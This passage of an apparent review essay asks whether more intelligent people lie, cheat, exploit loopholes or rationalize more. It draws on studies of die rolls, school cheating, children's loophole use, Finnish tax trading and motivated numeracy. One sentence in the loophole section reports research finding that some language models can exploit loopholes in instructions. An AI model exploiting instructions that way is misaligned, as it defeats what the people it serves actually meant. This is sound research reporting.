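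The published version, *Is there a link between intelligence and lying?* (2023), covers the mind game as well as the die roll and makes much weaker claims. Its abstract reports only "limited evidence" that more intelligent people lie more when a charity benefits, and omits the earlier claim that they are honest when the money is for themselves. The charity result is plausible, since lying for a good cause damages a person's self-image less, but it needs more support. The omission of the claim about selfish lies matters more here, because the working paper had seemed to confirm what Ruffle and Tobol found in Israel.

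In *Separating Will from Grace*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Piovesan (2013) had participants toss a coin in private and paid only those who reported the white side. Some report sheets hinted that cheating was an option, and some suggested that other people had cheated. According to Ruffle and Tobol, participants with higher cognitive reflection scores were more likely to cheat. Perhaps some of the less reflective participants reported the toss truthfully because cheating never occurred to them. If so, the link between reflection and cheating should be weaker among participants whose sheets hinted that cheating was an option.

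The title of that study alludes to a wider debate between two opposing hypotheses, which the researcher Sebastian Speer describes in an interview published by the Rotterdam School of Management (2020). Under the Will hypothesis, people are tempted to cheat by default, and honesty takes mental control. Under the Grace hypothesis, honesty comes naturally, and cheating takes the control needed to override it. If intelligent people have more of this control, they should be more honest under the Will hypothesis and cheat more under the Grace hypothesis. Both hypotheses could be right, but for different people or different tasks.

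Kaushik and colleagues list further studies in which more able people cheated more. The studies used laboratory tournaments with audits, real exams in an undergraduate psychology course, a trivia quiz repeated in class and a creative task for schoolchildren. The tasks have little in common, and most depend on performance, which makes it hard to compare cheating by more and less able people. A pupil who can honestly answer 18 out of 20 questions can falsely claim only two more, while one who can answer five can claim 15.

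*More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* (Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes three experiments in which participants had to keep up a deception over dozens of questions. Two of the experiments used imaginary speed dates. Inside a brain scanner, each participant answered yes-or-no questions from eight fictional characters, two for each topic, with opposite views, such as a devout Catholic and a firm atheist. A smiling face appeared whenever the answer matched the character's opinion. Participants were supposed to make every character want a second date. The researchers could identify lies because participants had stated their real opinions in a questionnaire the day before.

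In the other experiment, participants played a spy game in a Warsaw park and were then interrogated about it. They earned about €3 if they were fully honest and about €60 if they concealed the details of the game. Across all three experiments, most people were either honest or deceptive nearly all the time, so the researchers classified each person as one or the other.

They had complete data for 102 of the 154 participants. Their estimates give the odds of choosing deception as

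log(odds) = 0.63R + 0.17E + 0.36(R × E)

where R is the score on Raven's matrices and E is extraversion, both in standard deviations from the average. The formula sets the chance for somebody average on both at 50 percent. It gives these chances for people one standard deviation above or below average:

| | Introvert | Extravert |
|---|---|---|
| Lower matrix score | 39% | 31% |
| Higher matrix score | 52% | 76% |

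Intelligence made a much larger difference among extraverts. Sarzyńska and colleagues suggest that extraverts care more about social rewards and that clever ones expect to get them by lying. People with lower scores may have learned that their lies fail.

None of this deception broke a rule. The speed-date instructions explicitly allowed participants to reach the goal by being honest or by adapting their answers, and nobody pretended that the dates were real people. The spy game practically invited them to deceive the interrogator. A clever participant may have understood sooner that agreeing with every character would win, much as a good poker player bluffs without being dishonest in everyday life. The experiments are therefore better evidence about using deception when it is allowed than about cheating.

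This may also explain why some of the results conflict. People with higher cognitive ability seem more honest when the lie is obvious, forbidden and for their own gain, as in the findings from Israel. They may lie more when deception is a legitimate strategy, when the opportunity takes some thought to notice, or when somebody else benefits. But researchers proposed these distinctions mostly after seeing the results, and nobody seems to have varied all of them in a single large experiment.

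### Cheating at school

Cheating at school is common enough that researchers can study it without inventing a task. *Individual differences and counterproductive academic behaviors in high school* (Cuadrado, Salgado and Moscoso, 2020) cites a survey of more than 23,000 American high-school students in which 51 percent admitted to cheating on a test and 75 percent to copying homework. Researchers have linked such conduct to intelligence since at least 1928, when Hartshorne and May reported on cheating, lying and stealing among more than 10,000 children. They estimated the correlation between intelligence and an idealized combination of all their tests of deception at −.50 to −.60.

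Modern estimates are much lower. In 2015 the psychologists Paulhus and Dubois pooled 22 estimates and found a correlation of −.21 between intelligence and academic dishonesty. According to the Paulhus Lab, every study in the review that measured behaviour linked lower ability to more cheating, so the correlation is unlikely to come only from clever pupils hiding their cheating in surveys.

A later meta-analysis by Cuadrado and colleagues covered a wider range of misconduct, including truancy and deliberate lack of effort, and found a correlation of −.19. The correlation was −.31 for tests of general mental ability, −.19 for tests of acquired knowledge, and near zero (.04) for tests of fluid reasoning. The fluid reasoning result seems to conflict with the results from the Jerusalem mall, where matrix puzzles predicted honesty well. However, the same meta-analysis found −.26 for a group of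 traditional intelligence tests that included Raven's matrices, so the near-zero correlation may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the tests.

Weak pupils may cheat more simply because they gain more by it. Suppose two pupils with the same scruples both want to pass an exam. The weaker one has a 30 percent chance of passing honestly and an 80 percent chance with hidden notes, if not caught. The abler one's chances are 95 and 98 percent. Teachers catch and fail one cheat in ten. Cheating would then raise the weaker pupil's chance of passing from 30 to 72 percent (0.9 × 80) but lower the abler pupil's from 95 to 88 percent.

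*Counterproductive Academic Behaviors and Academic Performance* (Salgado, Cuadrado and Moscoso, 2022) adds a psychological reason based on prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risks when they expect a gain and accept them when they expect a loss. By this reasoning, students who expect to fail are more willing to risk cheating than students who expect to pass.

Their meta-analysis is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it. Academic misconduct correlated at −.40 with academic performance, about twice the figure for intelligence. But part of that correlation must come from misconduct lowering performance, because students who skip classes learn less. When the researchers analysed several traits together, the standardized effect of intelligence on misconduct was −.20 and that of conscientiousness was −.28, so intelligence still predicted less misconduct among equally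 conscientious students.

A die roll removes the difference in need, because a point is worth the same number of shekels however good someone is at puzzles. If less able people lie more even there, need cannot be the whole explanation. This argument currently depends heavily on Ruffle and Tobol's two samples. In some real examinations and class quizzes, abler students cheated more, which is a further problem for the argument and for any simple account based on need.

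### Being good at lying

Unlike falsely reporting a die roll of 6, most lies that matter outside a laboratory take skill, because the liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and answer questions about it. If intelligence helps with this, more intelligent people are better able to deceive, regardless of how inclined they are to do so.

Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, asked 400 Polish adults for their views on divisive public issues. Each participant then argued aloud for their real opinion on one issue and for the opposite opinion, speaking for at least two minutes each time without preparation. They did the same in writing for another issue. Three readers judged whether each of the four statements reflected the person's true opinion. The readers saw only transcripts of the spoken statements, so tone of voice and facial expression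 could not influence them.

Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues found that people who scored higher on Raven's matrices told more believable lies when they spoke, but not when they wrote. The researchers think time to plan and edit cancels the advantage. Even for spoken lies, intelligence explained only about 3 percent of the variation in credibility. Verbal fluency, working memory and the ability to switch between tasks explained no additional variation. The researchers also cite an experiment by Michels and others that found no link between intelligence and the ability to lie undetected, though it had only 55 participants.

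The advantage is small partly because lying is not very difficult. Across the 247 samples in one meta-analysis, people distinguished lies from truths with 54 percent accuracy, barely better than chance. Extra intelligence can't help a liar much when most listeners are that bad at spotting lies. It might help more under skilled questioning, or with a lie that has to be kept up for years.

Skill could still affect willingness indirectly. According to a theory that both Polish papers discuss, people treat a lie as one possible way out of an awkward situation and consider how hard it will be to lie successfully. Clever people will more often judge that they can do it, and each success encourages the next attempt. The speed-dating results are consistent with this, but nobody measured whether the deceptive participants had a history of successful lies. If the theory is right, die-roll experiments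 could understate how often clever people lie when lying takes some skill.

### Creative people and manipulative people

Some researchers attribute dishonesty to creativity instead of intelligence, arguing that creative people are better at thinking up justifications. They usually cite a 2012 paper by Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely. According to Ruffle and Tobol's summary, creativity predicted dishonest reporting across the paper's five studies, while cognitive reflection and vocabulary, measured in one of them, did not. Journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers over doubts about the data, which Gino denies falsifying. The 2012 result is weak evidence about creative people until independent researchers confirm it.

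*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* pooled 48 samples and found no consistent link between general mental ability and narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Psychologists call these three exploitative traits the Dark Triad. The result counts against the idea that highly intelligent people tend to have exploitative personalities, and also against the opposite theory that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate for lower ability.

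### Giving and voting

People can also do good when nobody would punish them for not doing it. *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 1.2 million Swedes by the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson. Nearly all of them were men who took the army's intelligence test in their late teens. Official records showed whether each person later gave to charity, voted in a European Parliament election or owned a car that ran on alternative fuel.

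Men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40 percent more likely to donate, 31 percent more likely to vote and 14 percent more likely to own such a car. These are relative differences, so if 10 percent of men with average scores gave to charity, about 14 percent of men with IQs of 115 would. Education accounted for part of the link, but income did not, so higher-scoring men were not giving more merely because they had more money.

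Elinder and Erixson also compared 5,786 pairs of male twins. The estimates fell by about half, which suggests that family background explains much of the link, but the twin with the higher score was still more likely to vote and to give. The difference for cars was no longer statistically significant. The tax agency recorded only donations above a certain size, and no register records informal help, such as helping a neighbour move house, so the study could have missed much of the good that men with lower scores do.

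The result makes it harder to argue that clever people behave well only because they fear punishment. In Denmark, Epper and colleagues had similarly found that young men with better grades gave more to a stranger. But not voting and not giving to charity break no rules, and a generous person may still cheat. If Drouvelis and Pearce's tentative finding about charity is correct, concern for others could even be a reason to lie.

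## Loopholes: keeping the words and defeating the purpose

The die-roll experiments gave people a clear instruction that they could follow or break. Most instructions in daily life are less clear, so someone who dislikes one can look for a reading that suits them better. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* reports that when the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman told his five-year-old to put down a tablet, the child set it on the table and kept watching videos.

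### Loophole, misunderstanding, refusal or exception

This counts as a loophole only if the boy knew what his father wanted. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, classify responses to an instruction by which of its possible meanings they fit. Compliance fits the meaning the speaker intended. A loophole fits another meaning that the words allow. Non-compliance, such as keeping the tablet and saying no, fits none.

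An honest misunderstanding can look like a loophole. A toddler who had only heard "put it down" about breakable things might set the tablet on the table and think he had obeyed. Ullman ruled this out, telling the child development website BOLD that the boy clearly knew what he meant. A parent who is less sure could watch how the child interprets the same words on other occasions. If "put the tablet down, there's cake" brings him running to the kitchen, he understands the phrase and takes it literally only when that suits him.

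A legitimate exception is the reverse of a loophole, because it breaks the words of a rule but respects its purpose. If the boy picks the tablet up again to call his mother because the kitchen is on fire, he disobeys his father's words but does nothing his father would object to. Adults tend to blame people for violating the spirit of a law, but they are lenient about exceptions. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Hannikainen and others in which people did not blame those who had violated only the letter of a law, even though they said the law had been broken. Between the ages of four and nine, children also grow more lenient towards someone who breaks the letter of a rule but not its spirit.

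### The abilities a loophole demands

To find his loophole, the boy had to know what he wanted, work out what his father wanted, notice that the two conflicted, and see that the instruction had a second meaning. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) lists these four requirements and finds that some language models can meet them.

He also had to guess how his father would react. The excuse works only if a misunderstanding is believable, so he had to think about what his father would believe he had understood. Psychologists call this higher-order theory of mind. Bridgers and colleagues expected it to develop at around ages five to seven, along with the use of loopholes. Laura Wagner, a developmental psychologist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that lying takes similar skills. Children under three or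 four lie badly because they struggle to work out what other people know.

An intelligence test measures only some of the skills needed to use a loophole. Vocabulary questions and puzzles show how well someone understands words and spots subtle patterns, but a person can do well on both and still misjudge how much a loophole will annoy their father.

### How children learn to use loopholes

Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said that 45 percent of the children were currently using loopholes and that another 15 percent had done so in the past. Children who used loopholes typically did so every few days to every few weeks. When a parent told one child to do some reading, the child read a single sentence. Another child was told "Stop jumping on that couch" and moved to a different couch.

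On average, the habit began at 5.6 years, peaked at 7.4 and tapered off at 9.3. The last figure is probably too low, because it includes only the 62 children who had already stopped. It leaves out, for example, a fifteen-year-old who still looks for loopholes and would eventually raise the average. Parents can also mistake a child's confusion for a deliberate use of loopholes. Some said their children had started at two, but Bridgers and colleagues think it more likely that those children hadn't understood.

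*Learning Loopholes* (2025), by the same research group, reports four studies with 733 participants. In one of them, children judged how much trouble a child in a story would get into. Four-year-olds expected a child who used a loophole to get into as much trouble as one who ignored the parent, but children aged five and older expected the loophole to cause less trouble. In another study, children aged five to ten predicted that other children would be more likely to use loopholes when their goals conflicted with the parent's.

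The researchers also tested whether children could invent loopholes. According to Murthy and colleagues, an experimenter told children about a child who wanted to be a little tricky and gave three examples. In one of the study's stories, a father says it is time to get in the tub, and his son climbs into the empty bathtub and keeps playing with his Legos. The children then suggested tricks for six new stories. Older children thought of more loopholes, and Scientific American reports that children could invent them reliably by age eight. Children therefore seem to recognize loopholes some years before they can readily invent them.

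These results suggest that using a loophole takes a certain level of understanding, but they don't show that more understanding leads to more loopholes. Eight-year-olds differ from five-year-olds in many ways besides reasoning ability, including how many chores they are given. Parents also report less loophole use in the teenage years, even though children's grasp of what other people mean keeps improving into adolescence. If ability were the main influence, loophole use should keep rising too. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that it falls because older children can't plausibly claim to have misunderstood, and because loopholes become less funny. Parents may also give teenagers fewer orders or see less of what they do. Because the studies compare children of different ages, they can't show whether cleverer children use more loopholes than their classmates.

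### When a loophole stops being cheaper than refusal

People use loopholes partly because they expect to get into less trouble than if they refused. Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to rate stories about children. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than open refusal, and they thought parents would find it funnier. Some parents in the survey said similar things about their own children, and one explained that it was hard to punish something people do all the time.

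The advantage of a loophole may depend on whether the other person thinks it was deliberate. One nine-year-old heard about a child who was told to stop playing on the Xbox and picked up a PlayStation instead. The nine-year-old said the child would be in no trouble if confused, and in a little trouble if it was deliberate. A loophole can also make things worse. Bridgers and colleagues point out that a child who hears "stop hitting your sister" and starts kicking her might get into more trouble than one who keeps hitting.

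Parece and colleagues tested whether the advantage still holds when the act is morally wrong. They gave 360 adults short stories about other adults, half neutral and half moral. In a neutral story, Omar's housemate says "no bouncing balls in the kitchen", and Omar bounces his basketball in the living room instead. In a moral story, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch, and a friend tells him to put it back. Finn puts it back and takes a different package. The table shows how loopholes compared with open refusal, in points on a scale from 0 to 10.

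| Loophole compared with refusal | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Less trouble | 1.14 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Speaker less upset | 1.28 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Funnier | 1.13 | 0.15 (not significant) |

In a second experiment, 150 adults saw the loophole and the refusal side by side and chose the one that would cause more trouble. They chose the loophole an estimated 15 percent of the time in neutral stories and about 32 percent of the time in moral ones. Most still thought refusal would cause more trouble in the moral stories, but the loophole's advantage was much smaller. A later version of *Skirting the Sacred* adds an experiment in which 453 people judged blame, permissibility and offence, and the moral context again made a difference.

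The loopholes in the moral and neutral stories may differ in how much harm they do. Omar's housemate at least gets a quiet kitchen, but Finn's neighbour is still missing a package. Parece and colleagues think harm may be the explanation, though they have not tested it. They also decided themselves which stories were moral, and participants may not have agreed.

### A model of the choice

Bridgers and colleagues sketched a theory of how people find loopholes. It starts from the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a listener works out what a speaker means by imagining how the speaker would choose words to be understood. This gives each possible meaning a probability. If acting on the most likely meaning would turn out badly for the listener, the listener starts a "loophole search" and weights each meaning by how useful it would be.

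Suppose the boy thinks there is a 95 percent chance that his father wants him to stop watching, and a 5 percent chance that his father only wants the tablet on the table. If the second meaning is 30 times as useful to him, the first has a weight of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the second has a weight of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. The second meaning has the larger weight, although he still believes that his father almost certainly meant the first.

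In 2024, Peng Qian and colleagues developed the idea into a full model. Their listener weighs their own interests against the speaker's and also expects a social penalty for seeming uncooperative. A simplified version, with an extra term for effort, gives the value of an action as

U = G + wS − qF − e

where G is the listener's own gain, S is the speaker's gain, and w is the weight that the listener gives to the speaker's wishes. F is the penalty for defiance, q is the chance that the speaker will treat the action as defiance, and e is the effort of finding a loophole.

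In this invented example, the boy gives his father's wishes a weight of 0.3, and the penalty for defiance is 12.

| Choice | Boy's gain (G) | Father's gain (S) | Chance of the penalty (q) | Effort (e) | Value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| Use the loophole | 10 | 0 | 40% | 1 | 4.2 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | −2 |

The loophole is the boy's best choice here, and it beats complying as long as the chance of the penalty is below 50 percent. If his father were certain to treat the loophole as defiance, as people roughly expected in the moral stories, it would be worth −3 and the boy would do best to comply. With a penalty of only 1, refusing would be worth 9 and the loophole 8.6, so he would do better to refuse. Loopholes are therefore most attractive to people who don't want to obey but face a heavy penalty for refusing.

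### What intelligence could change

A more intelligent child could find the second meaning with less effort, and a child who never notices it can't use it. The more intelligent child could also be less likely to get the penalty, if they pick a more believable reading or are better at acting confused. With no effort and a 30 percent chance of the penalty, the loophole would be worth 6.4.

But intelligence could also make the penalty more likely. A father who accepts that a slow child misunderstood him may not believe the same of a bright one. A child who is good at predicting reactions will also realize sooner when a loophole won't work, and may comply for that reason.

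Reasoning ability does not determine how much the boy wants to watch, how strict his father is, or how much he cares about his father's wishes. If he gave those wishes a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.3, complying would be worth 7, more than even the cleverer child's loophole. This weight is an input to the model, so only evidence about people can show whether it is linked to intelligence. More intelligent people may also care more about others. Elinder and Erixson found that Swedish men with higher test scores were more likely to give to charity.

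### Tax savings among Finnish investors

Adults often have reason to look for a favourable reading of the tax rules. In *IQ and Stock Market Trading*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011) studied one legal way of paying less tax. They linked Finnish men's army intelligence scores, on a scale from 1 to 9, to the men's share trades from 1995 to 2002.

An investor who sells a share at a loss can usually deduct the loss from gains on other shares. Suppose the tax on gains is 30 percent, and somebody has one share that is up 10,000 euros and another that is down 6,000. If they sell only the first, they owe 3,000 euros in tax. If they sell both in the same year, they owe 1,200. Many people don't sell both, because investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit economists call the disposition effect.

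Grinblatt and colleagues compared the shares each man sold on a given day with those he kept, which gave them more than 1.2 million observations. In their example, a man is about to sell one of two shares and has no reason to prefer either, except that one has fallen by more than 30 percent. He would sell the fallen share 20 percent of the time if he had the lowest intelligence score, and 29 percent of the time if he had the highest. The gap was wider in December, when investors tend to sell losing shares for tax reasons. The journal version of the study, *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012), also reported more aggressive tax-loss trading by high scorers.

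This is good evidence that more intelligent investors are better at saving tax legally, but not that they use more loopholes. Finland put no limit on deductions for losses, and HMRC uses the term "tax planning" for claiming a relief that the law openly offers. A sale comes closer to a loophole if the investor immediately buys the same shares back, because they have claimed a loss on shares they never really gave up. (American law disallows the deduction if they buy the shares back within 30 days.) The Finnish estimates count a sale the same way whether or not the investor bought the shares back.

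High scorers may also have sold their losing shares for reasons largely unrelated to tax. They followed the crowd less when buying shares and timed the market better. Holding on to losing shares tends to reduce returns even before tax, so by selling them, high scorers may have been avoiding another common mistake.

### Ability, wealth, education and paid advice

High scorers in Finland also had larger portfolios, so they had more tax to save. Grinblatt and colleagues controlled for wealth and age, so money alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Education is harder to rule out. The researchers point out that Finnish education is free and of uniformly high quality, so the scores are less likely to reflect who went to a good school. But high scorers may still have studied for longer and learned more about tax. Trading records also don't show whose idea a sale was. Some investors probably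 thought of it themselves, and others may have followed a tip from their bank.

Paid advice matters even more for elaborate tax avoidance, which clients can buy ready-made. They need only money and a willingness to sign, because the adviser supplies the ingenuity. Suppose there are 1,000 people with high intelligence scores, of whom 300 are wealthy, and 1,000 with low scores, of whom 100 are wealthy. If advisers sell a scheme to a fifth of the wealthy people in each group and to nobody else, it will have 60 users among the high scorers and 20 among the low scorers, even though intelligence makes no difference among equally rich people.

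Controlling for wealth would remove the gap, but it would also hide any role ability played in making people rich. Ability can similarly help people reach the senior posts needed to commit large frauds.

### Creative compliance in business

Companies can use loopholes on a larger scale. The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how companies kept debts out of their accounts, call this creative compliance. For example, if a law on workers' rights applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, the owner of a firm with 90 could avoid the law by splitting the firm into two companies of 45 that shared an office and a boss.

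It is hard to tell whose intelligence an arrangement like this reflects. A lawyer may have thought of it, an accountant may have checked it and the owner may have approved it. Another owner who turned down the same arrangement might have understood it just as well. A company's use of loopholes is therefore weak evidence of any one person's ability, and a large company can afford specialists however able its chief executive is.

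Kaiser's study of Swedish firms does at least measure the top executive's intelligence. It found that high IQ was more strongly associated with cautious accounts in firms with rule-based accounting, which is where one might expect clever executives to exploit precise rules if they made a habit of it. This is only slight evidence against such a habit, because cautious accounts can also postpone tax and a firm can exploit rules that have nothing to do with its accounts.

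### What is missing for adults

None of this research directly relates adults' measured intelligence to how often they use loopholes. Bridgers, Parece and their colleagues didn't test their adult participants' intelligence, and the participants judged other people's use of loopholes. The Finnish study measured intelligence but looked at a tax saving that the law openly allows. Findings about crime or lying can't substitute for direct evidence, because using a loophole carries different risks and may cause less guilt.

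A direct test would give people of varying ability the same ambiguous rule and the same reward for exploiting it, without access to advisers. The researchers would also have to ask participants what the rule's author meant and which other readings the words allow. Behaviour alone wouldn't show whether someone who complied had missed the loophole or had seen it and chosen not to use it.

If high scorers were twice as likely to spot the loophole but half as willing to use it, both groups would use it equally often.

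## Motivated rationalization: whether better reasoners make better excuses

Someone who breaks a rule or uses a loophole often has a reason why it was acceptable. A driver parks in a disabled bay, reasoning that it is late and nobody will need the space. A scientist leaves out an awkward measurement, reasoning that the instrument was probably faulty. Either reason could be correct, or it could be a motivated rationalization that the person accepted because it was convenient.

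Intelligence might make motivated rationalization worse, since a clever person can build a better case for whatever they want to believe. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly on political questions, because it is easy to find people who want opposite answers to them.

### More biased, equally biased or better at arguing

Suppose researchers show people some evidence and record who interprets it correctly. Some of them will welcome the correct answer and others will not. The chance of a correct interpretation is then roughly

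P = b₀ + b₁A + b₂W + b₃(A × W)

where A is a person's ability in standard deviations from the average, and W is 1 if the correct answer is welcome and 0 if it is not. A person's bias is the difference that W makes, which is b₂ + b₃A. If b₂ is 0.10 and b₃ is zero, everybody is 10 percentage points more likely to be right when they like the answer. If b₃ is 0.05, the gap is 5 points for somebody one standard deviation below average in ability and 15 points for somebody one standard deviation above. Intelligence increases bias only if b₃ is positive.

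Clever people could instead be as biased as everybody else, with b₃ at zero. Most research on *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side, suggests this. In an experiment by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, American students read about a car unusually likely to kill the occupants of other cars in a crash. About three quarters of the students wanted to ban the car from American roads when it was German, but only about half thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford. Students who scored high on the SAT, a college entrance exam, were as biased as those who scored low. In a 2013 review with Maggie Toplak, Stanovich and West concluded that myside bias has very little to do with intelligence.

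Clever people may also be as blind to their own biases as others are. People have a *bias blind spot* when they think biases affect others more than themselves. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several common biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. People with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. This finding is about self-knowledge, since someone can underestimate a bias without having more of it. Participants with no blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

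The psychologist David Perkins asked people to list arguments on public issues and found that those with higher IQs listed more for the side they favoured, but hardly more for the other. Their conclusions aren't necessarily more biased, because a less able person may be as convinced by one poor argument as an abler person is by five good ones.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that ability increases bias comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which correlates strongly with intelligence, and then asked them to interpret a small table of results from a fictional experiment. For some participants the experiment was about a new cream for skin rashes. One version had these results:

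| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw the four counts but not the percentages in the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not.

The people who used the cream did worse than those who did not. Of the users, 223 out of 298 (about 75%) got better, compared with 107 out of 128 non-users (about 84%). Two shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream works. One is to look only at the users and notice that far more of them got better (223) than worse (75). The other is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 107 non-users who did, which ignores that many more people used the cream than did not.

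Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The rows were cities with and without a ban, and the columns were cities where crime went down and cities where it went up. Kahan and colleagues made two versions by swapping the column headings:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Version 1:* ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
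| *Version 1:* no ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |
| *Version 2:* ban | 75 | 223 | 25% |
| *Version 2:* no ban | 21 | 107 | 16% |

In version 1 the shortcuts suggest that the ban works, but the cities with a ban did worse. Version 2 is the reverse, with the shortcuts suggesting that the ban backfires although the cities with a ban did better. A liberal Democrat, who would probably like the ban to work, can therefore reach a pleasing but wrong answer to version 1 without much thought, but has to work out the proportions to reach a pleasing answer to version 2. For a conservative Republican it is the other way round.

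Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. Among people in the top tenth for numeracy, three quarters answered the skin cream versions correctly, and political views made no difference. Only 57 percent of them answered the gun versions correctly. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got seven of the nine numeracy questions right with people who got three right. The table shows how much more likely, in percentage points, the higher scorers were to interpret the gun data correctly.

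| | Correct answer welcome | Correct answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 | +11 (not significant) |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 | +3 (not significant) |

Numeracy clearly helped people find the correct answer only when they would welcome it. As a result, the highly numerate were more divided. Among people with low numeracy, those who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among the highly numerate, the gap was 45 points, so b₃ in the formula was positive. The 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be small.

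Kahan and colleagues call their explanation *identity-protective cognition*. One citizen's opinion about guns has practically no effect on crime, so being wrong does that citizen no harm. Disagreeing with friends and coworkers, however, can lose them trust and even work. It can therefore be rational for each person to interpret evidence the way their group expects, and more able people can do this more effectively.

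On the unwelcome tables, the highly numerate did no better or worse than others, apparently because they stopped checking once they had an answer they liked. This result is often taken to mean that clever people reason themselves into error, but stopping early is closer to a convenient lack of curiosity than to inventing an excuse.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment in 2017 with 1,596 people and found the same pattern. Nurse and Grant also found it among 504 Australians, in a version about climate change instead of guns. Other teams have mostly failed to find it.

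Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported an early failure to replicate the effect in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*. They found that people were biased, but not that more numerate people were more biased. Kahan objected strongly. In an email reprinted in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told them that their study differed from his in sample size and in how widely participants varied in numeracy and ideology. His complaint was fair, since they had only 55 participants.

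Later studies were much larger. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, tested 746 people, most of them British. Their political table was about whether stricter entry rules reduced radicalization among immigrants. People interpreted it more accurately when the result suited their worldview, but this bias was no larger among the highly numerate. The researchers ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 people they had planned for. The numeracy test was also too easy to separate the fairly numerate from the very numerate, with an average of 5.4 correct answers out of 7. Participants had to spend ten minutes researching the topic online beforehand, which might have changed how they approached the table. Even so, the relationship between numeracy and bias was nowhere near statistically significant.

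In an American experiment with 1,202 online participants, each person interpreted six tables: two where the correct answer pleased liberals, two where it pleased conservatives, and two with no political content. Some people got easy numbers and others got hard ones. The researchers again found a partisan bias of similar size at every level of numeracy. It appeared even on the easy tables, so difficult arithmetic was not the only cause. However, through a design oversight, one of the two shortcuts always gave the correct answer. The experiment therefore did not recreate the situation in which Kahan and colleagues expect numerate people to gain most, where a quick answer is both wrong and unwelcome.

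*The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) came closer to the original result. The researchers showed 3,050 Americans data on whether mask mandates reduced infections, and promised two thirds of them $1 for a correct answer. If people make partisan errors because accuracy doesn't matter to them, payment should reduce those errors. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers for people one standard deviation below and above average in numeracy.

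| | Unwelcome answer | Welcome answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, unpaid | 41% | 45% | 4 points |
| More numerate, unpaid | 34% | 49% | 15 points |
| Less numerate, paid | 40% | 39% | −1 point |
| More numerate, paid | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

More numerate participants were more biased in both the paid and unpaid groups. The difference was significant among paid participants (p = .023) but fell just short among unpaid ones (p = .073). On unwelcome tables, the more numerate unpaid participants even did worse than the less numerate. If that result is real, their numeracy made them less accurate.

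There are reasons for caution. When Chung and colleagues split participants by question order, unpaid participants were biased only if they took the numeracy test after seeing the table. A stable trait should not depend on question order. Payment did not make people more accurate overall. It seemed to reduce bias among conservatives and increase it among highly numerate liberals, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result may be a fluke.

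*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and others, is harder to classify. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, who ran a later replication, list it among those with mixed results. In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they cannot choose the analysis that gives the most striking result.

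Their own study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), is the strongest test so far. Kahan had argued that replications failed because they used small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel of randomly selected Americans, which one of the original authors had confirmed was representative enough. They preregistered the study and showed each participant a table with the original numbers, about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

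People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to interpret the table correctly when the result suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy about equally whether the result was welcome (a coefficient of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110), and the estimate of b₃ was 0.002. On gun control, the original topic, the more numerate people showed less bias. People below the median in numeracy were 19 points more accurate when they liked the answer, compared with 2 points for people above it. That comparison includes perhaps 470 people, too few to show that numeracy reduces bias, but it doesn't support the claim that numeracy increases bias.

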